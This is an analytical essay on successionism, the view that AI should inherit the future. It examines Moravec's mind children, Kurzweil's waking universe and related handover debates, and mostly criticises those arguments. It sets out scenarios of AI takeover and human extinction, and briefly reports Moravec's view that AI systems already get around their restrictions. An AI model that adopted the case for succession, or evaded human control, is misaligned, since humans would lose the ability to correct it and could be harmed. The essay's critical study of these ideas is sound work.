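# Arguments from evolution and cosmic destiny for handing the future to AI

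## What the arguments claim and the terms they use

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity. One well-known argument for it starts from natural history. Life on Earth began as single cells and later produced animals with brains, then a species that does science and builds thinking machines. Proponents conclude that intelligence is where evolution, or the universe itself, is heading, and that AI should inherit the future because it is the next stage.

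The idea comes in several versions. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a universe that "wakes up". The AI researcher Hugo de Garis used the name Cosmists for people who would build godlike machines despite the danger. Effective accelerationism, an online movement founded in 2022, appeals to thermodynamics. The view also has a following inside the AI industry. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium on the subject that drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

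A successor is an AI, or a civilisation of AIs, that replaces humanity as the main shaper of the future, whether or not that is good. Daniel Faggella, the entrepreneur who organised the symposium, wants what he calls a worthy successor, an AI so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself", according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

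### The common form

Stripped of their details, the arguments run through four steps:

1. Evolution, or the universe as a whole, shows a long trend towards greater intelligence.
2. The trend has value or authority: it is good that it should continue, or it tells people what their part in things is.
3. AI can continue the trend better than humans can.
4. So people should build AI successors and not stand in their way.

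A trend argument starts from a direction in evolution or the cosmos and draws a conclusion about what people should do. It can be very short. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis in which "man evolved to mine the silicon" and humans are a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing more to do. The argument depends mostly on the word "to", which presents something that happened as something that was meant to happen.

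A trend argument draws a conclusion about value from two factual claims, that the trend exists and that AI can continue it. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no value claim follows from factual claims alone, which philosophers call the is-ought gap. A trend argument therefore also needs a bridge premise, a value claim that connects "things are going this way" to "we should help them go this way".

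The claim that the trend has value or authority is meant to be that premise, but value and authority support the conclusion in different ways. Someone who thinks more intelligence would be good would have a reason to want more of it even if intelligence had been declining for a billion years, so the history is at most evidence that the project can work. Someone who thinks the trend has authority needs the account of that history to be correct, and must also explain how a direction in nature could oblige anyone to follow it.

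Claims that AI will inevitably take over often serve as both forecasts and recommendations. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoted on Oxford University Press's OUPblog, said in 2023 that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He was forecasting this, not recommending it. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks much of the AI industry has settled into a similar forecast, which he calls the "silent consensus" and rejects. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball told a lecture audience that people in the industry share an intuition that machines will take over as society's driving force, without agreeing that this is good. Ball has since published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

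A forecast that succession will happen whatever people do gives no one a reason or a duty to help bring it about. The closest it comes is the argument that somebody will build the successor anyway, and a careful builder would be better than a careless one. But that argument rests on competition between builders and would apply equally if the universe had no direction. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for the mix of prediction and endorsement. It argues that thinking about AI's dangers is painful, so ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will attract followers. That may be right, but it would not show that the ideologies are false.

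A weaker step in the argument is the claim that AI can continue the trend better than humans can. AI could very likely do better than humans working alone, but the relevant comparison is with humans who have AI working for them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, suggested at the New York symposium that AI could just be a tool, though most of the room disagreed with him. If intelligence can grow as far under human direction as without it, a person could accept and even welcome the trend and still see no need for a successor.

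### Four outcomes

Even someone who accepts the whole argument still has to say what happens to people. Supporters and critics of successionism both tend not to distinguish between four outcomes: humans merge with machines, humans survive without control, humans die out and AI replaces them, or humans keep control.

In a merger, people turn themselves into something new, for example through brain implants or uploading (copying a mind into software). The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of all these views, insists that this differs from replacement. Torres writes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that those who want a merger want the new beings to be transformed humans, and that many of them strongly object to building separate machines that displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island". But a merger need not include everyone, and for those left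 out it looks a lot like replacement. A biologist at the New York symposium told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how best to combine with humans and then control its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make it through.

Humans might instead live on, possibly in great comfort, while AI makes the decisions that matter. In Elon Musk's picture of this, people become "like pet Labradors" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes ways humans could lose control, from a sudden takeover by a single hostile system to a slow process in which people cede control as AI systems replace them across the economy, politics and social life.

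Handover means deliberately giving AI the final say over society's decisions, whether or not humans go on living. Many writers, including Teslo, use the word more narrowly for a future in which humanity survives and entrusts its direction to AI. People already delegate many decisions to AI systems, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, gives his own AI coding session as an example. But a programmer can still discard a result he dislikes, whereas nobody could overrule the AI after a handover.

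Replacement means that humans die out and AI carries on. One researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he was "okay with it", reasoning that human writing had trained the machines, so the human spirit would in some sense survive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts extinction and permanent loss of control under one heading, as people who only want to warn about AI reasonably can, since they regard both as catastrophes. An advocate has to separate them, because asking people to give up control permanently is different from asking them to die.

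Some people want a new kind of being to run the world while ordinary humans live on. Torres calls this the coexistence view and finds it implausible. Humans would be useless to such beings and would use up resources, so Torres doubts that the beings would keep them around for long. This is a serious worry, but it assumes that the new rulers would keep only what is useful to them. People maintain nature reserves and care for elderly pets even when they get no practical benefit from doing so. Whether an AI would have a similar attitude depends on what it values, which we can't infer from its power alone.

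Opponents of successionism want people to keep control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 2026, treats keeping control as a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then achieve them reliably. On that definition, people could keep control of what they care about without commanding every machine. They could also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted enough of the systems they rely on. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a stable plan for keeping control once superintelligence exists. Not building it is the only alternative to handover he knows of that isn't at least as bad.

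Advocates differ on which of these outcomes they favour or would accept. Kurzweil hopes for a merger. Moravec is content for humanity to fade away like an aged parent, and de Garis's Cosmists would go ahead at the risk of extinction. The essayist Scott Alexander, as Teslo reads him, favours letting a fully aligned AI (one that is trying to do what people want) arrange the world for everyone, which would leave humans alive but not in charge. Musk's preference is unclear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (quoted in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, 2026). Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement, and Teslo thinks Musk has accepted the possibility. Taken literally, the post doesn't specify whether any humans would still be alive.

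### Intelligence, consciousness and moral patients

Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and plan well enough to reach goals in many kinds of situation. An observer can test for it by setting problems. Consciousness is having experiences, such as the pain of a toothache. A being that feels nothing isn't conscious, however cleverly it behaves. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient and a car is not, although damaging a car may wrong its owner.

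Intelligence and the capacity for experience don't always occur together. Hardly anyone supposes that a chess program enjoys winning, though it beats every human player, and a newborn baby feels pain though it can do very little. Whether a machine with very general intelligence would have experiences is an open question. Some philosophers think that any system that processes information in the right way would be conscious, whatever it is made of, and others think that experience depends on a living body. Most accounts base moral patienthood on consciousness, and in particular on the capacity to feel good or bad. A few would also include a being that had desires and projects of its own but no feelings. On any of these accounts, a high score on intelligence tests doesn't settle whether a machine is a moral patient.

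This is a problem for the trend argument. If machines without experiences spread through the galaxy and solved harder and harder problems, the trend towards intelligence would continue, but there would be no one for whom things could go well. An advocate can accept this and still say that intelligence is valuable. According to Vox, Faggella instead says that the "flame of consciousness" may be what is rarest and most precious, and that humanity is the torch that currently carries it. On that view, consciousness has to continue, and machines' progress in mathematics is no evidence that they are becoming more capable of feeling.

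### Two arguments that do without a trend

Some people reach a similar conclusion by thinking about government. Mills reports that some people at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, hold such a view. They think that once AI has proved better than people at jobs such as curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for humans to insist on keeping control. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

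Mills attributes this thinking to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Mowshowitz finds this denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover.

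The argument doesn't depend on evolution or the cosmos, and it would be just as strong if evolution had no direction. One difficulty with it is that people disagree about what a government should aim for, and much of politics consists of that disagreement. Human drivers and self-driving cars are easier to compare because everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. Another difficulty is that many people value having a say for its own sake.

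The argument partly conflicts with successionism. Its justification for AI rule is what AI would do for humans, so it requires an AI that cares about what humans want. The successionists Vox describes think it is wrong to align AI with human values in the first place.

A different argument rests on the lives that AI minds might lead. If such minds could have experiences far better than any human's, and in enormous numbers, a future full of them might contain much more good than a human one. Faggella uses this idea alongside his cosmic language, and the two are easy to mistake for one argument. The argument from better lives requires that AIs be conscious, that their lives go well, and that more good lives make for a better future even when the beings living them replace others. It doesn't require a trend. It also doesn't obviously require humans to leave, because a large universe might have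 room for both. Someone who concludes that humans should make way because AI minds would have wonderful lives still has to show that people would be in the way.

### What the case depends on

People who argue about succession often disagree both about what will happen and about what would be good. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, describes the dispute over whether AI is humanity's protector or its successor as one of "opposing forecasts and evaluations". Some speakers in the study expect superintelligence to save people from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Others value AI because it could carry life from Earth, or at least a record of human knowledge and DNA, into space. People who agree on all these forecasts can still disagree about whether humanity should step aside.

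On the factual side, the trend argument depends on whether evolution tends towards intelligence, or whether a few lineages happened to evolve brains while most life thrived without them. It also depends on whether the laws of physics make intelligent life likely or only possible. It matters, too, whether AI minds would be conscious and what they would want, because a successor would shape the future.

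Even if all of those questions had answers, the moral questions would remain. Can the direction of a natural process give anyone a reason to help it along? Is wanting humanity to continue a prejudice, like favouring one's own race, or a legitimate loyalty? If the successors did not share human aims, what would make their civilisation worth having?

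## Moravec: intelligent machines as humanity's children

The idea that machines are humanity's descendants is almost as old as Darwin's theory of evolution. The future novelist Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* came out. Rekveld, in *darwin among the machines*, knows of no earlier text that describes people as building their own evolutionary successors.

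In his letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life. He argues that machines are selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals are shaped by natural selection, so "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expects humans to become to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thinks the machines will treat people kindly because they need people to build, fuel and repair them. But he concedes that machines may one day reproduce by themselves, which would remove that reason for kindness.

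Butler ended his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, though it's hard to tell how much of it he meant. Two years later he wrote a second piece, in which he described machines as extra limbs of the human body and said it was a mistake to expect them to triumph over mankind. The two pieces cover both the idea that machines will replace humans and the idea that humans will merge with them. They also show that someone can believe machines are overtaking humans and still want to fight it.

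### Culture as a second inheritance

Hans Moravec, a longtime roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned Butler's idea into an argument for welcoming the machines. He made it in his books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in articles and talks in the years between.

Moravec's argument in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the first book, is about information. It starts with the billion or so bits of DNA from which a person grows, which evolution took three billion years to find by blind trial and error. Evolution then produced nervous systems that could learn. Learning is a faster kind of evolution, since an animal can try out a new behaviour without growing a new body. Language let people pass on what they had learned, and books and computers now store much of it outside anyone's head. Each person therefore has both a genetic and a cultural inheritance.

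A person's genes usually survive in children and relatives, but in *Mind Children* Moravec complains that too much of what a mind has worked to acquire dies with its owner. Machines could preserve it. He argues that once they can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture will no longer need humans to carry it, and human DNA will be "out of a job". The machines would be our descendants through culture, as children are through genes.

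Moravec's argument relies less on an evolutionary trend than it appears to. He calls evolution blind and says that it gave people foresight "perhaps by accident". At the end of *Mind Children*, he presents the growth of intelligence as a goal that people can choose. He assumes that what matters most about humanity is its culture and its minds, and concludes that whatever carries them on is humanity's heir.

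Many people would accept part of that premise. Adoptive parents pass on a language and a way of life without passing on any genes, and their children are still considered their heirs. But much of human culture consists of things people do with their bodies and families, such as cooking, dancing, raising children and burying the dead. A machine could store a record of all these practices and have no use for them. And even if machines can carry culture without people, it doesn't follow that people should go, since machines could also carry it alongside them.

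### Four generations of robots

Moravec also gave dates, starting from an estimate of the brain's computing power. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which sends the brain about a million signals, each carrying ten results a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out one result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave ten trillion instructions a second, or 10 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

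The computing power that a dollar could buy had grown a thousandfold every twenty years since about 1900. A desktop computer of the late 1980s was a million times too weak to match a brain, so at that rate desktop computers would need forty years to catch up. Using the neuron count or the volume instead of a compromise between them would change the estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but would move the date by less than seven years. A bigger weakness is the assumption that the rest of the brain works much like the retina.

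*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gives a schedule for this. In it, each decade brings a new generation of robots with roughly thirty times the computing power of the last, equivalent to a thousandfold gain in twenty years.

| Generation | Dates | Computing power | Comparable animal | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | Sees, moves and handles objects well enough for many different jobs |
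| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learns from success and failure, like a trained animal |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million MIPS | Primate | Simulates the world, so it can rehearse actions and imitate others |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30 million MIPS | Human | Reasons about its simulations and can design its own successors |

In April 2026 Moravec, aged 77 and retired, gave his first interview in many years, to a reporter for New York magazine. *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* (Handley, 2026) reports that Moravec thinks AI is advancing even faster than expected. His chart from the 1980s predicted that computers would catch up with the brain in 2028, which now looks like a good guess.

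Moravec was wrong about how advanced AI would be built. According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he expected people to design it module by module, each for a particular ability. Instead it came from neural networks, which develop their abilities by training on enormous amounts of data. Geoffrey Hinton was working on such networks in the same corridor as Moravec in the 1980s, but Moravec didn't take them seriously. He considered them a cargo cult, like building a control tower out of bamboo and expecting aeroplanes to land.

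Machine abilities also developed in a different order. Moravec wanted robots to retrace the evolution of animals, starting with seeing and moving, while other researchers perfected reasoning programs that would join the robots in the fourth generation. By 2026 language models could reason and write at a high level, but robots still struggled with housework. International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026) gives a 90% success rate for one company's robots on simple tasks in structured living rooms, which is roughly what Moravec expected of his first generation.

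Moravec's paradox, his best-known observation, helps explain this. Seeing and moving feel easy to people only because their ancestors had hundreds of millions of years of practice. Reasoning feels hard because it is new, and it is much easier to reproduce in machines. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list drawn up for the interview, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026) asks whether neural networks joined Moravec's robotics to the older reasoning programs or bypassed both. The second seems closer to the truth.

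### Retirement on Earth, competition in space

Moravec expected life after the fourth generation of robots to be comfortable at first. Robots would do all the work, and human voters would tax the robot companies to pay everyone a pension. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec proposes lowering the retirement age step by step until it reaches birth. By about 2050 people would live in what the 1994 talk calls "paradise with plumbing". People would still be in control at this stage. The robots would have no vote, and their makers would build the law into their characters so that the robots wanted to obey it.

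In Moravec's scenario, people could improve their own bodies, but only up to a limit. To go further, they would have to give up their vote, pension, police protection and right to live on Earth. In return they would get a severance payment and complete freedom in space. Moravec calls these former humans "Exes". Companies could become Exes too, when a firm on Earth failed and left behind an ownerless research division in orbit.

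Human law barely constrains the Exes. Former humans are free of it from the start. Former companies probably keep much of the corporate law built into them, but it matters less and less as they alter themselves without human voters to direct them. Both kinds of Ex redesign their own minds and bodies and compete with one another. An Ex that can't keep up with its neighbours will probably be eaten, and its matter, energy and useful thoughts used for others' purposes. Moravec expects the Exes to plan far ahead, but they can't foresee what others as complex as themselves will do, so "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter".

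That applies to morality as well. To stay somewhat stable, each Ex would divide its mind into a detailed design that it changes often and a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changes. Exes with effective constitutions would multiply, and the others would slowly die out. Over time the constitutions would become "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world".

Moravec does not expect humanity's retirement on Earth to last. Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile in Wired magazine, reports that he expected the machines in space to use up the materials around them and turn to the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec told Platt, adding that the takeover would be "swift and painless". He thought the machines might then recreate human civilisation as a simulation, out of interest in their own origins. By the end of *Robot*,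 he describes everything turning into an expanding sphere of pure computation.

In *After Life*, Moravec describes how people could join the machines. A robot surgeon scans a patient's brain one thin layer at a time, replaces each layer with a computer simulation and removes the tissue, until the whole mind is running on a machine. The idea has supporters. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley host who congratulated his guests on being the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. But Moravec doesn't expect uploading to preserve individuals for very long, because he thinks uploaded minds will swap memories and skills until each remembers mostly other people's experiences. He no longer wants to be uploaded himself, because he thinks it sounds uncomfortable and a bit painful.

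### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and well-known critic of AI, thought that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In a debate in Germany, he told Moravec that they were in effect discussing the genocide of biological humans. Moravec recalled the exchange in his 2026 interview. According to 虎嗅网, his reaction was that no species lasts for ever.

That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge, since killing a person is murder even though everyone dies eventually. Moravec would do better to point out that humanity could end without anyone being killed. If everyone alive chose to upload, or chose to have robots instead of babies, the last humans could die of old age. That would not be genocide, though it might be wrong for other reasons.

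In the future Moravec described to Platt, however, the machines take over an inhabited planet, and the people who die are those who accepted the offer of a safe retirement. Weizenbaum's word seems fair for that. Moravec insists that he only wants to give people a choice, since nobody has to buy a household robot or its cleverer successor. But someone who buys a robot to clean the bathroom has not agreed to human extinction, and a neighbour who refuses to buy one faces the same takeover.

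Moravec replies mainly with a family analogy. He told Platt that the robots will be "a continuation of us" and will no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

### What parents hope for

Most parents hope their children will outlive them. They love their children, have spent years raising them, and usually expect some care in return. They can expect their children to share some of their values, and they hope their children will have good lives. For Moravec's comparison to hold, at least some of this would have to be true of our relationship to intelligent machines.

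At the start, Moravec's household robots love their owners because their makers design them to. But after the Exes have rewritten themselves for many generations, he promises only that they will be interested in us, as we are interested in the origins of life. People are fascinated by the first bacteria, but they don't feel any duty to look after bacteria.

The unexpected route to AI matters most for the machines' upbringing. When Moravec wrote about mind children, he believed that humans would decide every detail of the machines' motives and write it into them, which is more control than any parent has. Neural networks don't allow that control. He now says that we'll have to make way for the machines in any case, and that the way they get around restrictions already shows how poorly such limits will work. In another respect, neural networks suit his analogy better than the robots he had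 planned, because they learn from an enormous stock of human writing, which is cultural inheritance in a fairly literal sense. But a machine can learn a culture without sharing its values, just as a confidence trickster can understand honesty very well without being honest.

Human parents can't guarantee their descendants' values in the long run either. A medieval peasant might be appalled by his descendants, but he would recognise much in them, because people in every century have felt pain, enjoyed company and loved their children. The Exes could edit out any of these traits, and competition would decide whether those who did so prospered. On Moravec's account, human values survive among them only if they are useful. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that companies are as good a comparison for AI as children are, and some of Moravec's heirs are companies.

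Parents may care most about their child having a good life, which a machine can't have unless it is conscious. Moravec thinks robots would be conscious, because a robot that models other people's feelings will also apply the model to itself and report that it is afraid or loving. He asks how anyone could prove it wrong. Perhaps nobody could, but a robot would make the same reports if its designers had programmed it to, so they are weak evidence of consciousness. Even if the Exes do have feelings, selection will preserve whichever ones help them compete. Moravec himself lists contentment among the traits whose long-term effects nobody can foresee.

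### Reputation, and those with nothing to trade

Moravec argues that former humans will probably stay "humanly decent" because decency will benefit them. A person can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex would have room in its memory for billions, so a cheat could never escape its record. Trustworthy Exes would find partners easily, and a good reputation would be very valuable because they might live for ever.

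This argument is sound as far as it goes, as a standard game theory model shows. Suppose that each honest deal is worth *b*, that cheating once brings an extra gain of *g*, that a cheat never gets another deal, and that the next deal always counts for a fraction *d* of the present one. Honesty is then the better choice as long as *g* is less than *b* × *d* / (1 − *d*). Future deals are worth only *b* to a short-lived being with *d* at 0.5, but 99 times *b* to a very long-lived one with *d* at 0.99, so hardly any fraud would be worth losing them.

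The same formula shows that the argument fails for partners with nothing to offer. For them *b* is zero, so any gain from robbing them is worth taking. Animals would be in that position, and so would retired humans on Earth once the machines no longer needed them as customers. Butler's machines were likewise kind because they depended on people, and he saw that the dependence might end.

Moravec could answer that the other Exes would be watching, and that anyone who mistreated the helpless would lose their trust. But reputation can enforce concern for the weak only if enough onlookers already feel it, and it can't create that concern. Companies that are cruel to animals can lose customers, but only because many customers care about animals. Where people don't care, a farmer can treat pigs badly and still be known as an honest man to do business with.

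The Exes might still agree out of self-interest to spare the weak, since any of them could fall behind one day. Moravec's 1994 talk describes no such agreement. He thinks humans who stay too long on Earth before becoming Exes may routinely be eaten, and compares the few who might escape to newly hatched turtles scrambling for the sea under a flock of hungry birds. Others might negotiate good terms for their absorption in advance, but they would need something the Exes wanted.

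## Kurzweil: the universe becomes intelligent

Like Moravec, Ray Kurzweil expects machines to fill space with computation, but he expects people to become part of those machines. Kurzweil developed an early reading machine for blind people and some of the first commercial speech recognition software, and he now works at Google. In his best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes what he calls the Singularity, a period when technology will change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects it around 2045.

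The book fits the Singularity into a history of the universe in six epochs. Each epoch has its own way of storing and processing information, and each produces the means to start the next.

1. Physics and chemistry. Atoms formed a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang and later joined up into molecules. Carbon can bond in four directions, so it could form large structures that hold a lot of information.
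2. Biology. Several billion years ago, groups of molecules began to copy themselves. Life eventually came to use DNA, which keeps a record of what has worked.
3. Brains. DNA built animals that could recognise patterns and store what they sensed. Humans could also imagine a different world and work out how to bring it about.
4. Technology. People made simple tools, and eventually machines that process information themselves. The brains of the most advanced mammals had grown by about a cubic inch every 100,000 years, whereas computers were doubling their capacity roughly every year.
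5. The merger of technology with human intelligence. Tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels add artificial thinking to the natural kind, until the artificial part does nearly all of it.
6. The universe wakes up. Intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute as efficiently as physics allows.

Kurzweil calls the sixth epoch "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe", and he means it literally. In a talk called *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), he estimates that intelligence will saturate the solar system in the 22nd century. If it can find a way round the speed of light, it could fill the whole universe within 300 years. He gets this figure by assuming that computing capacity grows a thousandfold every decade, which multiplies it by 10^90 in 300 years. The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe could hold about 10^90 bits.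 Kurzweil admits that beating the speed of light is a conjecture. Even at the speed of light, reaching the nearest large galaxy would take two and a half million years.

"Destiny" is an odd word for this, because Kurzweil thinks the resulting intelligence would choose what happens to the universe and could decide to stop expanding. He also argues that any civilisation with computers would fill its surroundings within a few centuries, and that we would have noticed, so humans are probably the first in nearly fourteen billion years. If he is right, the outcome depends on a single planet, and a bad enough war on Earth could keep the universe from becoming intelligent, at least until another intelligent species evolved.

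### Merger instead of replacement

Kurzweil insists that AI will not replace humanity. He expects the artificial part of intelligence to grow inside people, so that humans never give way to somebody else. "Future machines will be human, even if they are not biological," he writes. He keeps this view in his more recent book, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where he predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, making AI an extension of people rather than a competitor.

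This relies on Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern. The particles in a brain change within weeks, so he concludes that what lasts is the pattern they form. On this view, a pattern can grow or continue in a new material, and someone who gained artificial neurons one at a time would still be there at the end. This seems right for small additions, since nobody thinks a cochlear implant turns its owner into a different person.

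The difficulty is that, as Kurzweil's 2002 talk suggests, perhaps only one part in a trillion of future intelligence will be biological. He could reply that adults keep very little of what they thought at the age of two, and people don't regard that as a loss. But a child grows up with a human body and human feelings, while Kurzweil's merged people could redesign both. The result may still be called human, but its biological part might have little say in how it is run, just as the original villagers would have little say if their village kept its name but grew into a city of a trillion people.

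Kurzweil's definition of humanity doesn't distinguish a merger from a replacement either. He says the quality that will remain human after the Singularity is that our species seeks to go beyond its limits. Moravec's Exes would easily meet that definition, and so would an AI that killed everyone and then expanded into space. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether the people alive before the change still exist afterwards, and whether they agreed to it.

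Kurzweil expects the new intelligences to look after the people who refuse to merge, like devoted servants. This would take only a trivial part of their powers, but he expects them to do it because they will respect their biological heritage. That is close to what Moravec hoped for in the early generations of robots.

### Two forerunners

The idea that the universe is turning into a mind is older than the computer. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in the late 1930s, but the Church would not let him publish it, and it came out only after his death in 1955. He thought that consciousness increases as matter becomes more complex. Life had already covered the Earth with a biosphere, and human thought was adding a "noosphere", a layer of connected minds. Teilhard expected these minds to converge on the Omega Point, a union with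 one another and with God in which each would remain a person. He believed that Omega already exists and draws evolution towards itself, so for him evolution literally has a goal. Kurzweil's theory doesn't need such a pull, because each epoch builds on the last. Kurzweil also expects intelligence to spread outwards through space rather than converge.

John Barrow, a cosmologist, and Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, tried to turn a related idea into physics in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). Their final anthropic principle holds that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. This is a much stronger claim than the ordinary anthropic principle, which is that observers can only find themselves in a universe that allows observers. Tipler later described how life might last for ever in a universe that ends by collapsing. The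 collapse would release ever more energy, so minds could run ever faster and fit infinitely many thoughts into the finite time left. He borrowed Teilhard's name for the end state. In 1998, however, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes a collapse look unlikely. Barrow and Tipler wrote that their principle has no moral content, though they thought moral values could only last if it were true.

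### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains why the epochs get shorter with the law of accelerating returns, which he described in an essay of that name (2001). He argues that evolution uses the products of one stage to create the next, so progress accelerates. DNA and then brains each sped up what came after them, and engineers now use computers to design better computers.

In the simplest mathematical version, the speed of progress is proportional to the level already reached. A level *P* grows by *k* × *P* a year, which is exponential growth. If *k* is 7%, both the level and the speed of progress double every ten years, which is Kurzweil's estimate for technology as a whole. He adds that success attracts investment, so *k* itself rises over time.

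No single method improves forever. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and then transistors took over. Kurzweil counts the integrated circuit as the fifth method to keep computing on its exponential path, and expects a sixth. The assumption that a new method will take over when the old one reaches its limit is the least secure part of his law of accelerating returns. That has always happened in computing, but not in other technologies such as airliners, which fly at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s.

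Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the 21st century will see 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to double the rate every decade and count each whole decade at its final rate, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000. This difference matters less than the lack of a unit for measuring a "year of progress".

### The chart of milestones

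Kurzweil plots a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" to show that the acceleration goes back to the origin of life. The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so 10, 100 and 1,000 years are evenly spaced. In his own selection of events, two billion years separate the origin of life from the first cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line.

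Kurzweil had chosen the events himself, so he also plotted fifteen lists of key events, most of them by other people. The sources include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Together the lists form the same line, only thicker. He then used 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had produced by grouping the events from thirteen lists. These fall on a similar line.

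But a chart of this kind gives a straight line very easily. Suppose a list has events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so the gap after each event is 0.9 of that event's age. On logarithmic axes that is a perfectly straight line, whether the events are inventions, wars or anything else.

Not every list of events would give this line. If the events came every hundred million years, the gaps would all be equal and the line would be flat. The chart therefore shows that the people who made the lists chose events spread fairly evenly across the powers of ten. The spacing doesn't have to be exact, because on a chart that covers billions of years, the difference between a gap of 0.4 times an event's age and a gap of 0.9 times its age hardly shows.

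The 28 milestones fit this pattern. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, lists their dates, from which it is easy to work out the gaps. Here are six of them:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complex cells | 2.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.52 |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430 million | 220 million | 0.51 |
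| First humans and stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 0.75 |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 0.43 |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.50 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

Across the whole set, each milestone is typically about half as old as the one before, though the share ranges from 0.35 to 0.9.

This spacing may reflect how people remember history rather than how it happened. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that people and history books give equal space to successive periods going back in time, each twice as long as the last. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. With one milestone per period, the gap from each milestone to the next would typically be half the milestone's age, as in Modis's data. Schmidhuber's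 own list converged on a date around 2040. In *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, he notes that he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see that date, and he admits that he may have picked out the patterns that suited him.

Kurzweil replies that the line doesn't depend on his choice of events, because so many different lists agree. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but combining lists cancels out only each author's quirks, not any bias they all share. Fifteen people on the same street corner would all describe the nearest houses in more detail, and their agreement wouldn't show that those houses were built with more detail. The lists also aren't fully independent, since two of the fifteen are Modis's own.

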